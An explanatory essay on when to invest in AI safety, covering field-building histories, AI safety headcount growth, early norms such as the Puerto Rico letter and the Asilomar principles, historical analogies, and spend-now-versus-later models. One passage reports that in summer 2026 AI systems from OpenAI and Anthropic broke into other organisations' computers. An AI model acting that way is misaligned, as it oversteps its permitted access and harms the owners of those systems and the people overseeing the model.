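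According to a cryonicist's account, the cryobiologists then changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only firm that sold suitable storage vessels. By 2017, after some fifty years of cryonics, only about 250 people had been frozen. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much the hostility mattered, since both ideas may be hard or impossible to carry out. But AI safety in 2014 had some of the same features: a popular book, few technical papers and little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

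Karnofsky thought publicity had already produced exaggerated media stories, which could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject. He also thought promoting a line of research without support from leading AI researchers could make people take the subject less seriously.

Early research was also useful for finding out how serious the risk was. Karnofsky found that people in the field had very different intuitions about accidents. If researchers discovered promising ways to prevent accidents, others could work on the risk of deliberate misuse instead. If the problem proved large and difficult, technical work would become extremely valuable. Either result would help a student in 2020 choose a career, even if nobody ever used the techniques developed in 2016 in a real system.

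For these reasons, a funder who mainly wants to build a field should prefer early research problems that attract good people and teach them skills they can use elsewhere. By this standard, the experiments proposed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were a better choice than MIRI's foundational mathematics, regardless of which addressed the real danger more directly.

### How other fields grew

Muehlhauser studied the history of several young fields because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how to help AI safety grow. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked.

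Muehlhauser's most thorough case study is bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and medical scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on, so theologians, philosophers and others took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start one research centre, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for another in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that responded required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did, and many used a textbook by scholars at the Kennedy centre. He estimated that $10 million to $20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s played a major part in the field's growth.

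Bioethics took about two decades to spread from its first conferences to most medical schools, on a budget that Karnofsky's organisation could easily match. But American bioethicists had little competition. In Europe, medical associations kept their authority over medical ethics, and aspiring bioethicists had much less influence. Muehlhauser also thought the American funders were lucky to achieve as much as they did.

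The economic analysis of law grew from a small group at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Much of its early success was due to one organiser, Henry Manne, who set up fellowships that paid for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 went on to academic posts. Manne also ran courses for judges, and by 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended one. This training was a general-purpose resource in Ord's sense, because judges could apply the economics they had learned to any case that came before them. The field also benefited from having so many easy discoveries left. One early scholar recalled having an idea and getting the resulting article accepted by a major law review within four days.

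Neoliberalism took longer still. Its supporters met as a group of 26 in 1938, and Friedrich Hayek later persuaded many of them to cultivate academics and other intellectuals for decades instead of seeking quick political victories. When the economic crises of the 1970s discredited the prevailing ideas, neoliberals had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser doubted that other movements could copy this success, because neoliberal policies benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to promote them. AI safety had rich donors too, but its policies might well cost AI companies money.

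These histories make it plausible that a few million dollars and some patient organisers can build a field in twenty or thirty years. They don't show how often such efforts succeed, because Muehlhauser chose cases partly for their good sources, and historians write more about movements that succeeded.

### From dozens of people to a thousand

AI safety got its first large set of research grants in the summer of 2015. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that the Future of Life Institute had recommended 37 teams for funding, in subjects including computer science, law, policy and economics. The teams were to share about $7 million over three years from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000. That averages about $63,000 per team per year, roughly enough for a student or part of a more senior researcher's salary. Grants of that size could introduce many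 academics to AI safety, but they would not keep a group going for ten years.

Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell could already supervise students, so the centre did not have to wait ten years for its first supervisor. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would help to establish AI safety as a field of research and make the subject easier to learn and work on. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a renewal of $11,955,246 over five more years, partly to train more students.

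*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count of the field since then. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and other non-technical work. The same analyst estimated 300 and 100 in 2022, but counted fewer organisations. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 grows by 21% a year, almost exactly the rate needed to produce Ord's hundred hours.

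The agreement is partly an artifact of the counting method. The analyst counted every organisation at its 2025 size from the year it was founded, so the count includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. A commenter recalled that at most 30 people worldwide did this research in 2015, and the analyst agreed that the estimate of about 50 for that year was too high. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 35% a year. At that rate, the technical field would be a hundred times its 2015 size by about 2030.

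The numbers for 2025 are also rough. The analyst guessed them from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and readers thought some of the companies' teams were larger than listed. The field is still small by most standards. Olson (2026) thought, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* in March 2026, that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A commenter on the 2025 count estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If safety research grew by 21% a year, its share of all AI research would halve in about six years. If it grew by 35%, the share would stay about the same.

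So far, the field has grown at least as fast as Ord's claim requires, without an obvious plateau. But an hour of recruiting in 2015 may not have had the return he expected, because the compounding calculation assumes that recruits caused the growth. On the 2025 count, growth was fairly slow until about 2020 and then much faster, during years when AI became far more impressive. Many people who joined after 2020 may have done so because of what AI could do, and would have joined even if the field had been 10% smaller in 2015.

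Muehlhauser found that fields differ greatly in how much of their growth comes from outside events. When such events bring in many newcomers, early recruits contribute less by recruiting and more by teaching. An extra doctoral student in 2015 probably did not cause a hundred people to join by 2025, but by then she could have supervised several of the people trying to enter the field. MATS Research found that hardly anyone had time to supervise them.

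### The price of growing fast

Ord warned against growing the movement as fast as possible, because that could bring in people who contributed more noise than useful work, change its core values, or make it more likely to collapse.

Some dilution of experience is unavoidable as a field grows. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 20% a year always has about 16% of its members with ten or more years of experience. At 35% a year, the share is about 5%. If the field doubles every year, the share is about 0.1%, and nearly everyone learns the subject from people who have only just learned it.

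Newcomers may also have different goals from the founders, which isn't always bad. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks. This couldn't have happened without changing a field made up mostly of people from two institutes. But a field that kept its name and dropped its original concern would do little about the problem Ord wanted it to solve.

A collapse would waste much of the earlier recruiting. Tomasik pointed out that most past social movements no longer exist, either because they won or because people lost interest. If a movement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 47% chance of surviving for 25 years, so Ord's hundred hours become fewer than fifty on average. Reducing the risk to 2% a year raises the movement's expected size after 25 years by 29%, while increasing annual growth from 20% to 21% raises it by only 23%. This supports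 Ord's view that preventing collapse is a particularly important form of self-improvement.

Recruits may also train for the wrong problem. A student who followed MIRI's 2014 agenda learned mathematical logic and decision theory. In the 2025 count, only about ten of the roughly 600 technical researchers were at organisations working on such foundations, while far more people worked on the safety of large language models. The larger group may not be working on the right problem either, but students with a background in machine learning could move between topics more easily. Tomasik found that after years of study, his estimates of how much good various projects did still changed by factors of up to 100, and sometimes went from good to harmful. Anyone who recruits before learning how much good a project does may draw people into work that turns out to be a mistake.

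Ord answered that recruits can change direction. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reports that in the effective altruism movement they mostly didn't. Leaders had told members to help answer a question, not to follow a fixed ideology, but members' habits and attitudes still hardened. When the leaders' priorities changed, people complained that the new message did not represent the movement.

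A commenter replied that recruiting can be worthwhile even if few people change direction. Suppose that in 2015 you could either work on a cause for a year or recruit people who will do two years of work on it in total. You recruit, and by 2020 you have decided that another cause is ten times as important, but only a quarter of your recruits agree. Their six months of work on the better cause does as much good as five years on the old one. The other recruits do a year and a half of work on the old cause, which alone is more than the year you would have worked yourself.

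The example assumes that a year of recruiting yields two years of work that nobody would otherwise have done, and most of the doubts about early recruiting concern that figure. The post's writer accepted much of the reply but still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty. He wrote that people who spend their time persuading others become more fixed in their ideas and have less time to test them.

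## Setting norms and direction early

People, research fields and companies are hard to redirect once they have settled into one way of working. Ord used the term *course setting* for work that changes the direction of a long effort, and thought it was more valuable the earlier it happened. In his example, his own community of effective altruists might be building up specialists to fight one threat to humanity when it would do better to build up resources it could use against any threat. He counted his essay on timing as course setting too.

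The work saved by correcting a field's direction early depends on when most of the work happens. Suppose a field has 25 years to work on a problem and starts in the wrong direction. If it does the same amount of work every year, a ten-year delay in correcting its direction wastes 40% of the total. If its annual work grows by 20% a year, the same delay wastes only about 5.5%. For a growing field, the case for setting direction early therefore rests mostly on direction becoming harder to change later.

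A research field's direction probably becomes harder to change as the field grows. The few dozen AI safety researchers of 2015 could have changed their plans after a weekend of discussion, but a field of thousands has laboratories, students and reputations that depend on the old plan. AI research as a whole was already large, and each new company and class of students could make its habits harder to change.

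### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty with steering a technology early in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could have cheaply planned its streets to limit cars, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or suburbs. By 1970 the smog was obvious, but millions of people lived where they needed a car.

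Two of Ord's five effects conflict in the same way. Course setting favors acting early, but nearsightedness is a reason to doubt that anyone knows the right direction yet.

The dilemma is much worse for some kinds of steering than for others. Limiting the size of AI systems or forbidding certain experiments depends on knowing which systems are dangerous, and in 2015 nobody knew that. But researchers could already agree to tell other laboratories about any danger they found, treat safety as a normal part of their job, and not skip tests to finish first. These norms require almost no knowledge of how the technology will work, so people lose little by adopting them early.

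### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first large attempt to set such norms was a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) says it brought together leading AI builders from universities and companies with experts in economics, law and ethics. Its goal was to find research directions that would increase AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. According to the forum post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, they did not make the meeting public until it was over. Elon Musk and all three founders of DeepMind attended.

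An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed on 11 January. It called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The letter later gathered over 11,000 signatures. An attached document gave examples of suitable research, including legal and ethical questions about autonomous weapons, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted.

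The letter sided with those who wanted to start early. It called the research "timely" and said people could pursue concrete directions at once. But it gave no date for advanced AI, did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. This helps explain why Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord signed the same text as Yann LeCun, who seems to have thought it too early to act. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the three DeepMind founders and the president of the main American association for AI also signed. Andrew Ng is not on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

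Almost anyone in the field could sign the letter, so signing didn't commit them to much. However, it also described work on the benefits of AI as a significant expansion of a field that had mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose, which was an attempt to set a direction for the whole discipline. This might have worked even though the text was mild, because researchers had avoided the subject partly for fear of looking unserious. After 11 January they knew that the heads of several leading laboratories had called it important, and that their colleagues knew this too. In Yudkowsky's terms, the letter was a weak fire alarm, because it made the subject less embarrassing to discuss but didn't call for urgent action.

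In 2016 Karnofsky's staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This fits the idea that the letter changed what researchers felt able to say, but nobody had interviewed the same people before the letter came out.

### The Asilomar principles of 2017

Two years later the institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders spoke there. The participants produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, along with Musk and Stephen Hawking.

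The Asilomar principles went further than the letter. One was that teams should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety in a race. Another was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there was no consensus on those limits. A third called for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their number or quality.

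The first two require hardly any knowledge of future AI, and the second is guidance on how to act given that people lack that knowledge. The third looks similar, but it has little content until somebody works out which measures would control such a system, which no one could have done in 2017. It could still serve as a promise to work them out later.

Norms that don't depend on the technology are hard to enforce. A norm against cutting corners, for example, doesn't specify which tests a careful laboratory would run, so two rival laboratories can each sincerely deny breaking it. A precise rule would settle the dispute, but people can't write one until they know more about the technology. The early norm is therefore most useful if it later leads to a precise rule.

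### Szilárd's secret

People who wanted early action on AI often cited two historical successes, and MIRI had Katja Grace investigate both in 2015. The first was the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear research secret. In 1933, while living in Britain, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other, and he patented it in 1934. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), which draws on Grace's study, recounts that the War Office refused to keep the patent secret but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. By then Szilárd was warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

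Szilárd acted 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, and AI Impacts thinks he may well have expected a wait of 15 years or more. This makes him one of the best examples of someone acting long before a danger arrived. But according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, his patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and it is unclear which he wanted.

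His second attempt came after the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that before this discovery, only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron-driven chain reaction. Once the news was public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week of one another. Szilárd had planned to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

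Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his results, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published two articles. The second, on 22 April 1939, showed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on the subject. According to MIRI's summary, Joliot-Curie's publication led several world powers to start weapons programmes.

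Szilárd had more success afterwards. He got Fermi to withhold results on graphite, which was useful in reactors, and stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. Grace concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also gave information away in 1940, when Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had started to disappear from the journals.

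Szilárd's foresight gave him a few years when the idea was easy to keep secret because others were unlikely to think of it. Those years ended when somebody else made a discovery he could not control, and after that a single refusal to cooperate was enough to defeat his attempt at secrecy. People who set norms for AI face the same difficulty if one careless laboratory can cause a catastrophe on its own.

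Szilárd was trying to keep a weapon from a particular enemy on the eve of a world war, whereas the signatories in Puerto Rico wanted everyone who built AI to be more careful. Sharing safety results helps with that aim, and keeping everything secret would hinder it. Ord also expected companies and open academic research to play a larger part in AI than they had in the bomb.

Ord drew a different lesson about timing from the bomb. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory, he expected key ideas to leak within about two months to two years of a breakthrough. A company that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe at the end would therefore have rivals close behind it and almost no time for safety. He concluded that safety research had to happen alongside AI research. This is a stronger case for direct research than he had made in 2014, although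 it doesn't specify how many years before the danger the research should start.

### The biologists of 1975

Grace's other study was about a meeting at the same conference centre in February 1975, where biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, the question was whether anyone had ever succeeded at a task like AI safety. She had asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell what made such efforts look unpromising to him, and tested the conference against six features:

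- The problem is unlike earlier ones.
- Few respected scientists are worried about it.
- The prediction is complicated.
- The remedy is of little use for anything else.
- People get little feedback on whether they are succeeding.
- They start at least 15 years before the danger.

In 1972, Paul Berg of Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with DNA from a common gut bacterium. He planned to put the result into living bacteria, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg gave up the experiment after talking to colleagues. In 1973 a new method made such combinations much easier, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest kinds of experiment. Every scientist observed the pause, including those who disagreed with it. The conference then replaced it with guidelines that allowed most of the work under different levels of protection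 and ruled out a few experiments.

The guidelines came about three years after the first objection, and the dangers they addressed were immediate. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said the participants spent little time on anything that might arise in five years or more. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology long in advance. Many of the most respected people in the field were also worried, and three of the organisers won Nobel Prizes. The conference resembled AI safety in several ways, but not in the two that matter most to the dispute about timing. It shows that scientists can respond quickly to an immediate danger, which was closer to Hanson's view than to that of the people who cited the conference.

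It also isn't evidence that such rules prevent disasters, because the danger turned out to be close to nonexistent. Grace illustrated this with an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month. Better procedures that halve the risk of escape would halve the harm if the organism causes mild stomach aches, but if one escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month.

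The conference also improved safety in laboratories, where newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes in ways that shocked experienced scientists. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* adds that the conference shaped the biosafety levels for classifying such experiments. The scientists avoided most outside regulation as well. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the conference's real legacy as the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule.

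The reasons scientists complied with the Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA matter to anyone who wants to copy the idea. The US National Institutes of Health paid for most of the research and made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Scientists also feared that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last night of the 1975 conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told them what might happen to them in court if somebody got hurt, and by most accounts this frightened them into agreeing on recommendations the next day. It also helped that the field was small. The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, suspected that voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because competition is fiercer and commercial pressure is greater.

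AI in 2015 had hardly any of these advantages. Competing companies paid for much of the research, so no single funder could set the terms. Norms can still work where there are commercial interests, since biotechnology firms voluntarily followed the 1975 guidelines, and did so more strictly than most universities. But those guidelines gave firms instructions they could follow, which the 2017 principles mostly did not.

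Grace also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concern if his own work had been at stake. This is a reason to set norms early, whether or not anyone can foresee the technology, because researchers can judge a rule more fairly before they have a project that it would stop.

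### Too much attention, too soon

Early warnings can also do harm. Karnofsky feared they could lead to alarming press coverage and premature regulation. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably slow useful systems that posed few risks, and might drive research underground or abroad. Even quiet policy research could add to the danger, because people whose job is to study a risk have an incentive to attract attention to it.

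The organisers in Puerto Rico excluded the press so that participants could speak candidly. Their letter still made news, and Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed coverage by 13 outlets on the day it appeared. The biologists of 1975 had instead invited many journalists, and Berg believed this helped because nobody could call the meeting secret.

Karnofsky replied that staying silent would no longer help. The subject had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was a real possibility whatever he did. He was therefore interested in funding institutions that could give credible advice on when to regulate, even if that meant arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future. The recombinant DNA case suggests another reply, which is that some risk of regulation may make voluntary norms stronger. Fear of regulation was one of the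 main reasons the biologists agreed on rules of their own.

Safety researchers who seem confident that AI will come soon may also lose credibility if it does not, and people may then ignore their warnings about a later and more likely date. Cotton-Barratt raised this problem but did not say how to guard against it. The obvious way is to talk about probabilities and avoid naming a year, as the letter did.

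The recombinant DNA case is somewhat encouraging here too. The dangers did not appear, yet Berg thought the scientists had gained public trust by raising them openly. But those scientists relaxed their guidelines within a few years, as experiments gave reassuring results, whereas a warning about AI in 2050 can go decades without a test that would confirm it or let people withdraw it gracefully.

### The wrong picture of AI

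People who act early may also build their norms around a technology that never arrives. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. His bombs were small and burned indefinitely, so old battlefields stayed uninhabitable. A government that took Wells seriously in 1920 would have been right to worry about atomic weapons, but it might have planned for the wrong kind of bomb.

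AI safety ran a similar risk. A law written in 2015 to control agents that learn from rewards might not have covered the large language models that became the main concern ten years later. It might also have made it harder to stop focusing on those agents, because officials and companies would have built their procedures around the law.

The biologists expected to be wrong, so they recommended revising the guidelines frequently, and the authorities did revise them. But nearly all the changes loosened the rules, which is easy because it lets people do what they already want to do. If AI turned out to be more dangerous than the first guidelines assumed, somebody would have to tighten the rules after companies had invested billions based on them. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it suggests that early rules should at least make later changes easier, for example by requiring companies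 to keep records that a future regulator could use.

### The founding of OpenAI

A warning that AI may become the most powerful technology in history can also attract people who want to build it. In January 2015 Musk signed the open letter, and four days after its release he promised to fund the first large safety grants. In December he and the investor Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit company that would build advanced AI and share it. Sutskever, who had signed the letter as a Google researcher, became OpenAI's research director.

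Musk and Altman were worried about one company or one person controlling a superhuman AI. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quotes an interview in which Musk said many AIs were probably better than a few. The interviewer asked whether OpenAI would be helping a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs could contain an occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

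Alexander thought they were guarding against the smaller danger. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests so he can finish first. The usual hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a lead. But if she publishes her designs before she has finished testing them, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the least careful person in the world determines when it is first run.

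Alexander stated openly that the argument depends on a hard takeoff and on people being unable to control the AI unless they prepare in advance. He agreed that OpenAI's plan would make the most sense if progress were slow and control were easy. Even then, he thought its benefits would be small, because governments could break up or regulate a company that became too powerful. He considered monopoly a far smaller danger than extinction.

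Publishing everything was the kind of rule that required knowledge of the technology, because whether it was wise depended on how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control. OpenAI adopted the rule before anyone could answer those questions. It later gave up much of this openness, and it kept GPT-4's design and training methods secret when it released the model in 2023.

OpenAI could reverse its policy on publishing, but not the effect of adding another well-funded competitor to the race. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was already intensifying in 2015. He thought OpenAI might be a desperate move by people who cared about safety and saw no other way to stay near the front. If so, early concern about safety had helped create a new competitor without slowing the existing ones.

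It is hard to judge how much of this harm came from early concern. AI was attracting money anyway, and Google already owned DeepMind. Having safety-minded people inside a leading company also had advantages. John Schulman of OpenAI, for example, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out six months after the company launched.

In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build atomic bombs, and suggested that America pursue them too. The letter led to a government committee, but according to MIRI's summary, the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American effort. Ord describes three years of slow and badly run work, until Mark Oliphant, a visitor from the British programme, found that the American committee's head had filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. A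 warning can prompt people to start building a dangerous technology, but other events may matter more to how fast they build it.

### Norms under competition

The principle that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners has been severely tested since 2017, because several companies now compete to build the most capable AI. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Asilomar principles, no longer seems content with voluntary restraint. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people signed it. The institute's declaration of March 2026 opens by describing companies racing to deploy AI.

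These are the judgements of a campaigning organisation, not a measurement of how companies behave, but the organisation had good reason to want its own principles to succeed. Dario Amodei's appeal in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress also suggests that companies were not already doing so.

The norms may still have had some effect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their systems broke into other organisations' computers, and they told the public about it. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, whereas in 1974 every laboratory stopped the same experiments until the whole field had agreed on rules.

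## Spending money now or saving it

Ord's advice to leave most direct research until later is easier for donors to follow than for researchers, because money can be saved and a researcher's time can't. A researcher who agrees with him has to find other work in the meantime, such as recruiting, while a donor can buy shares and pay for the research later.

In the early 2010s, donors in the effective altruism movement debated whether to give now or later, mostly with charities for the world's poorest people in mind. In *Giving now vs. later*, Wise (2013) noted that donors who wait can earn interest and may learn which work is best. But they may become less generous as they age, and giving now encourages other people to give. Wise added that solving a problem sooner is better, since eradicating smallpox in 1967 instead of 1977 would have spared many people. That reason is much weaker for AI safety,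 because a safeguard does no good until there is a dangerous system to use it on.

### Interest and the growth of good deeds

In *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, Alexander described a talk in Berkeley where Robin Hanson told donors to invest their money and give it away just before they died. Hanson claimed that returns on investment had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years, and that invested money would therefore grow faster than the benefits of a gift. His example was Benjamin Franklin, who left money in a trust that grew to $7 million over two hundred years.

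The usual reply was that the benefits of giving compound too. The world's poorest people can earn 20% a year or more on extra money, while shares earn about 5% after inflation. Christiano (2013), in *Giving now vs. later*, thought this reply was mistaken because the fast growth is temporary. As a gift's benefits spread to more people, they end up growing only as fast as the world economy. Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, made the same point after a GiveWell employee cited compounding as a reason to give that year. If the fast growth never slowed, a few small gifts would eventually account for all the good in the world.

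Suppose the benefits of a gift grow five percentage points faster than the economy for 15 years, which roughly doubles its value. The donor gets this doubling whether she gives this year or next. If she waits a year, she gains a year of market returns and loses a year of growth at the world rate, which Christiano thought would leave her 1 to 2% better off. Giving now is better only if the opportunity is getting worse faster than that. A commenter objected that interest rates rarely exceed world growth, which is about 3% a year. This objection is stronger for money in a savings account than for money in shares.

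Christiano thought a growing community of people who share the donor's values might be an exception, because they would put their gains back into the same work. The argument for recruiting people into AI safety early uses the same reasoning.

### Waiting to learn

Christiano (2013) argued in *The best reason to give later* that a much more compelling reason to wait was that people had carefully studied only a tiny share of the ways to do good, so donors would probably find much better ones within a few years. If a donor expects to find a charity ten times as good in ten years, giving to the best one she knows today is only slightly better than wasting the money.

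However, if all donors wait, they will learn very little, because most of what they learn comes from funded work. Christiano therefore wanted to delay most giving but keep funding the small part that produced knowledge, including some of MIRI's strategy work. He thought movement building and research on the impacts of AI might have high enough returns to justify early spending, and he valued both mainly for what people would learn. Ord gave similar advice a year later.

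In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, Trammell (2018) stated the general rule that, leaving learning aside, a donor should wait if her money grows faster than the cost of doing a given amount of good. He thought the chance to learn should outweigh everything else for most effective altruists.

Doing good can become more expensive as donors use up the best opportunities. At the Berkeley talk, Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell said that childhood vaccination had been the best use of donations in the 1960s, but that 80% of children now received vaccines and the rest were very hard to reach. AI safety was at a much earlier stage, and Karnofsky still found few grants ready to make in 2016. For technical research, donors were mostly waiting for good opportunities to appear. But waiting could make it harder to influence AI developers, because it is easier to get their attention while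 they are few and small. Alexander thought the chance to affect how advanced AI turned out might be unusually valuable and might be gone in fifty years.

Some donors who plan to wait will never give. They can guard against this with a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that invests a gift until the donor recommends where to send it. The donor can't take the money back. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by MacAskill, someone who can't use such a fund and would probably break a promise to give later should perhaps give sooner, even if the gift does less good.

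### If AI arrives before the money is spent

Alexander estimated how likely the end of the world had to be before saving became a mistake. He imagined having $10,000 to give and fifty years to live. If he gave the money to Ethiopia at once, it would grow with the country's economy and do about $150,000 of good. If he invested it at 7%, he would have about $300,000 to give at the end. But if the world ended first, or no longer needed charity, he would have given nothing. He estimated that he would then have lost the chance to do $60,000 of good on average, because an early end would also cut short the gift's growth in Ethiopia. Saving was therefore better unless he was more than 70% sure that the end would come first. He had expected the opposite result, and admitted that the calculation had many problems.

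The threshold should be lower for a gift to AI safety, because the gift might help prevent the world from ending, and a saver who waits too long loses all of its value. If the world ends after ten years, a saver who missed the chance to give to Ethiopia has lost little, because that gift would have done little good by then.

Suppose a donor can spend a dollar on AI safety now, or invest it at 5% and spend it in ten years. There is a 30% chance that advanced AI arrives first, which would make the money useless. The invested dollar grows to about $1.63, and multiplying by the 70% chance that it is still useful gives:

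1.05^10 × 0.7 ≈ 1.14

On these figures, waiting is 14% better than spending now, but it would be worse if the chance of early arrival were above about 39%. The calculation covers only interest and the risk of being too late. The table adds one further assumption at a time.

| Further assumption | Value of a dollar spent now | Value of a dollar invested for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.14 |
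| Grants made now gain 5% a year in value, if AI takes more than ten years | 1.44 | 1.14 |
| A dollar does five times as much good if AI arrives within ten years, because the field is smaller | 2.20 | 1.14 |
| Donors choose grants twice as well after ten years | 1.00 | 2.28 |

Each of these assumptions changes the comparison by more than the 14% gained by waiting. If the value of grants made now grows by even 2% a year, spending now is slightly better than investing. Cotton-Barratt's argument about small fields makes spending now almost twice as good. But if later grants were ten times as good, as Ord thought plausible for direct research, an invested dollar would be worth 11.4 times as much as a dollar spent now. A donor in 2015 could therefore reasonably have funded recruiting at once and saved the money she had set aside for technical research.

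### A model of yearly spending

Most large funders don't choose between spending everything now and spending everything in ten years. They decide how much to spend each year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model in which donors make this decision once a decade. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed one. They assumed that a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that advanced AI turns out well. The model tracks three stocks:

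- Money, M.
- Research, R: everything that would help people make advanced AI safe if they had full control over it, including technical knowledge and skilled researchers.
- Influence, I: how much control the funder has over the way others develop AI, for instance through personal contacts or legislation.

With Cook's guesses for the constants, the stocks change each year as follows, where x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence:

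- Change in M = rM − x_R − x_I
- Change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R
- Change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The calculation then works like this:

1. Unspent money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The starting rate is so high because it includes new donors joining the movement.
2. Spending on research has steeply diminishing returns within each year. If the funder doubles a year's spending, she gets only 2^0.3, or about 1.23 times, as much new research.
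3. Old research loses 3% of its relevance a year, so half of it is gone after about 23 years.
4. Influence fades much faster and halves in about 2.8 years. It is easier to gain for a funder who already has some. But competition, c, makes it more expensive over time, and Cook guessed that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015.
5. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". More of one can partly make up for a lack of the other.
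6. The chance of success if AI arrives in a given year, Q, depends on preparedness that year. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.
7. Nobody knows the arrival date, so the user enters a probability distribution, p(t), for instance with a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The chance of success in each year counts in proportion to the probability that AI arrives then.

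The funder maximises the total over all years:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

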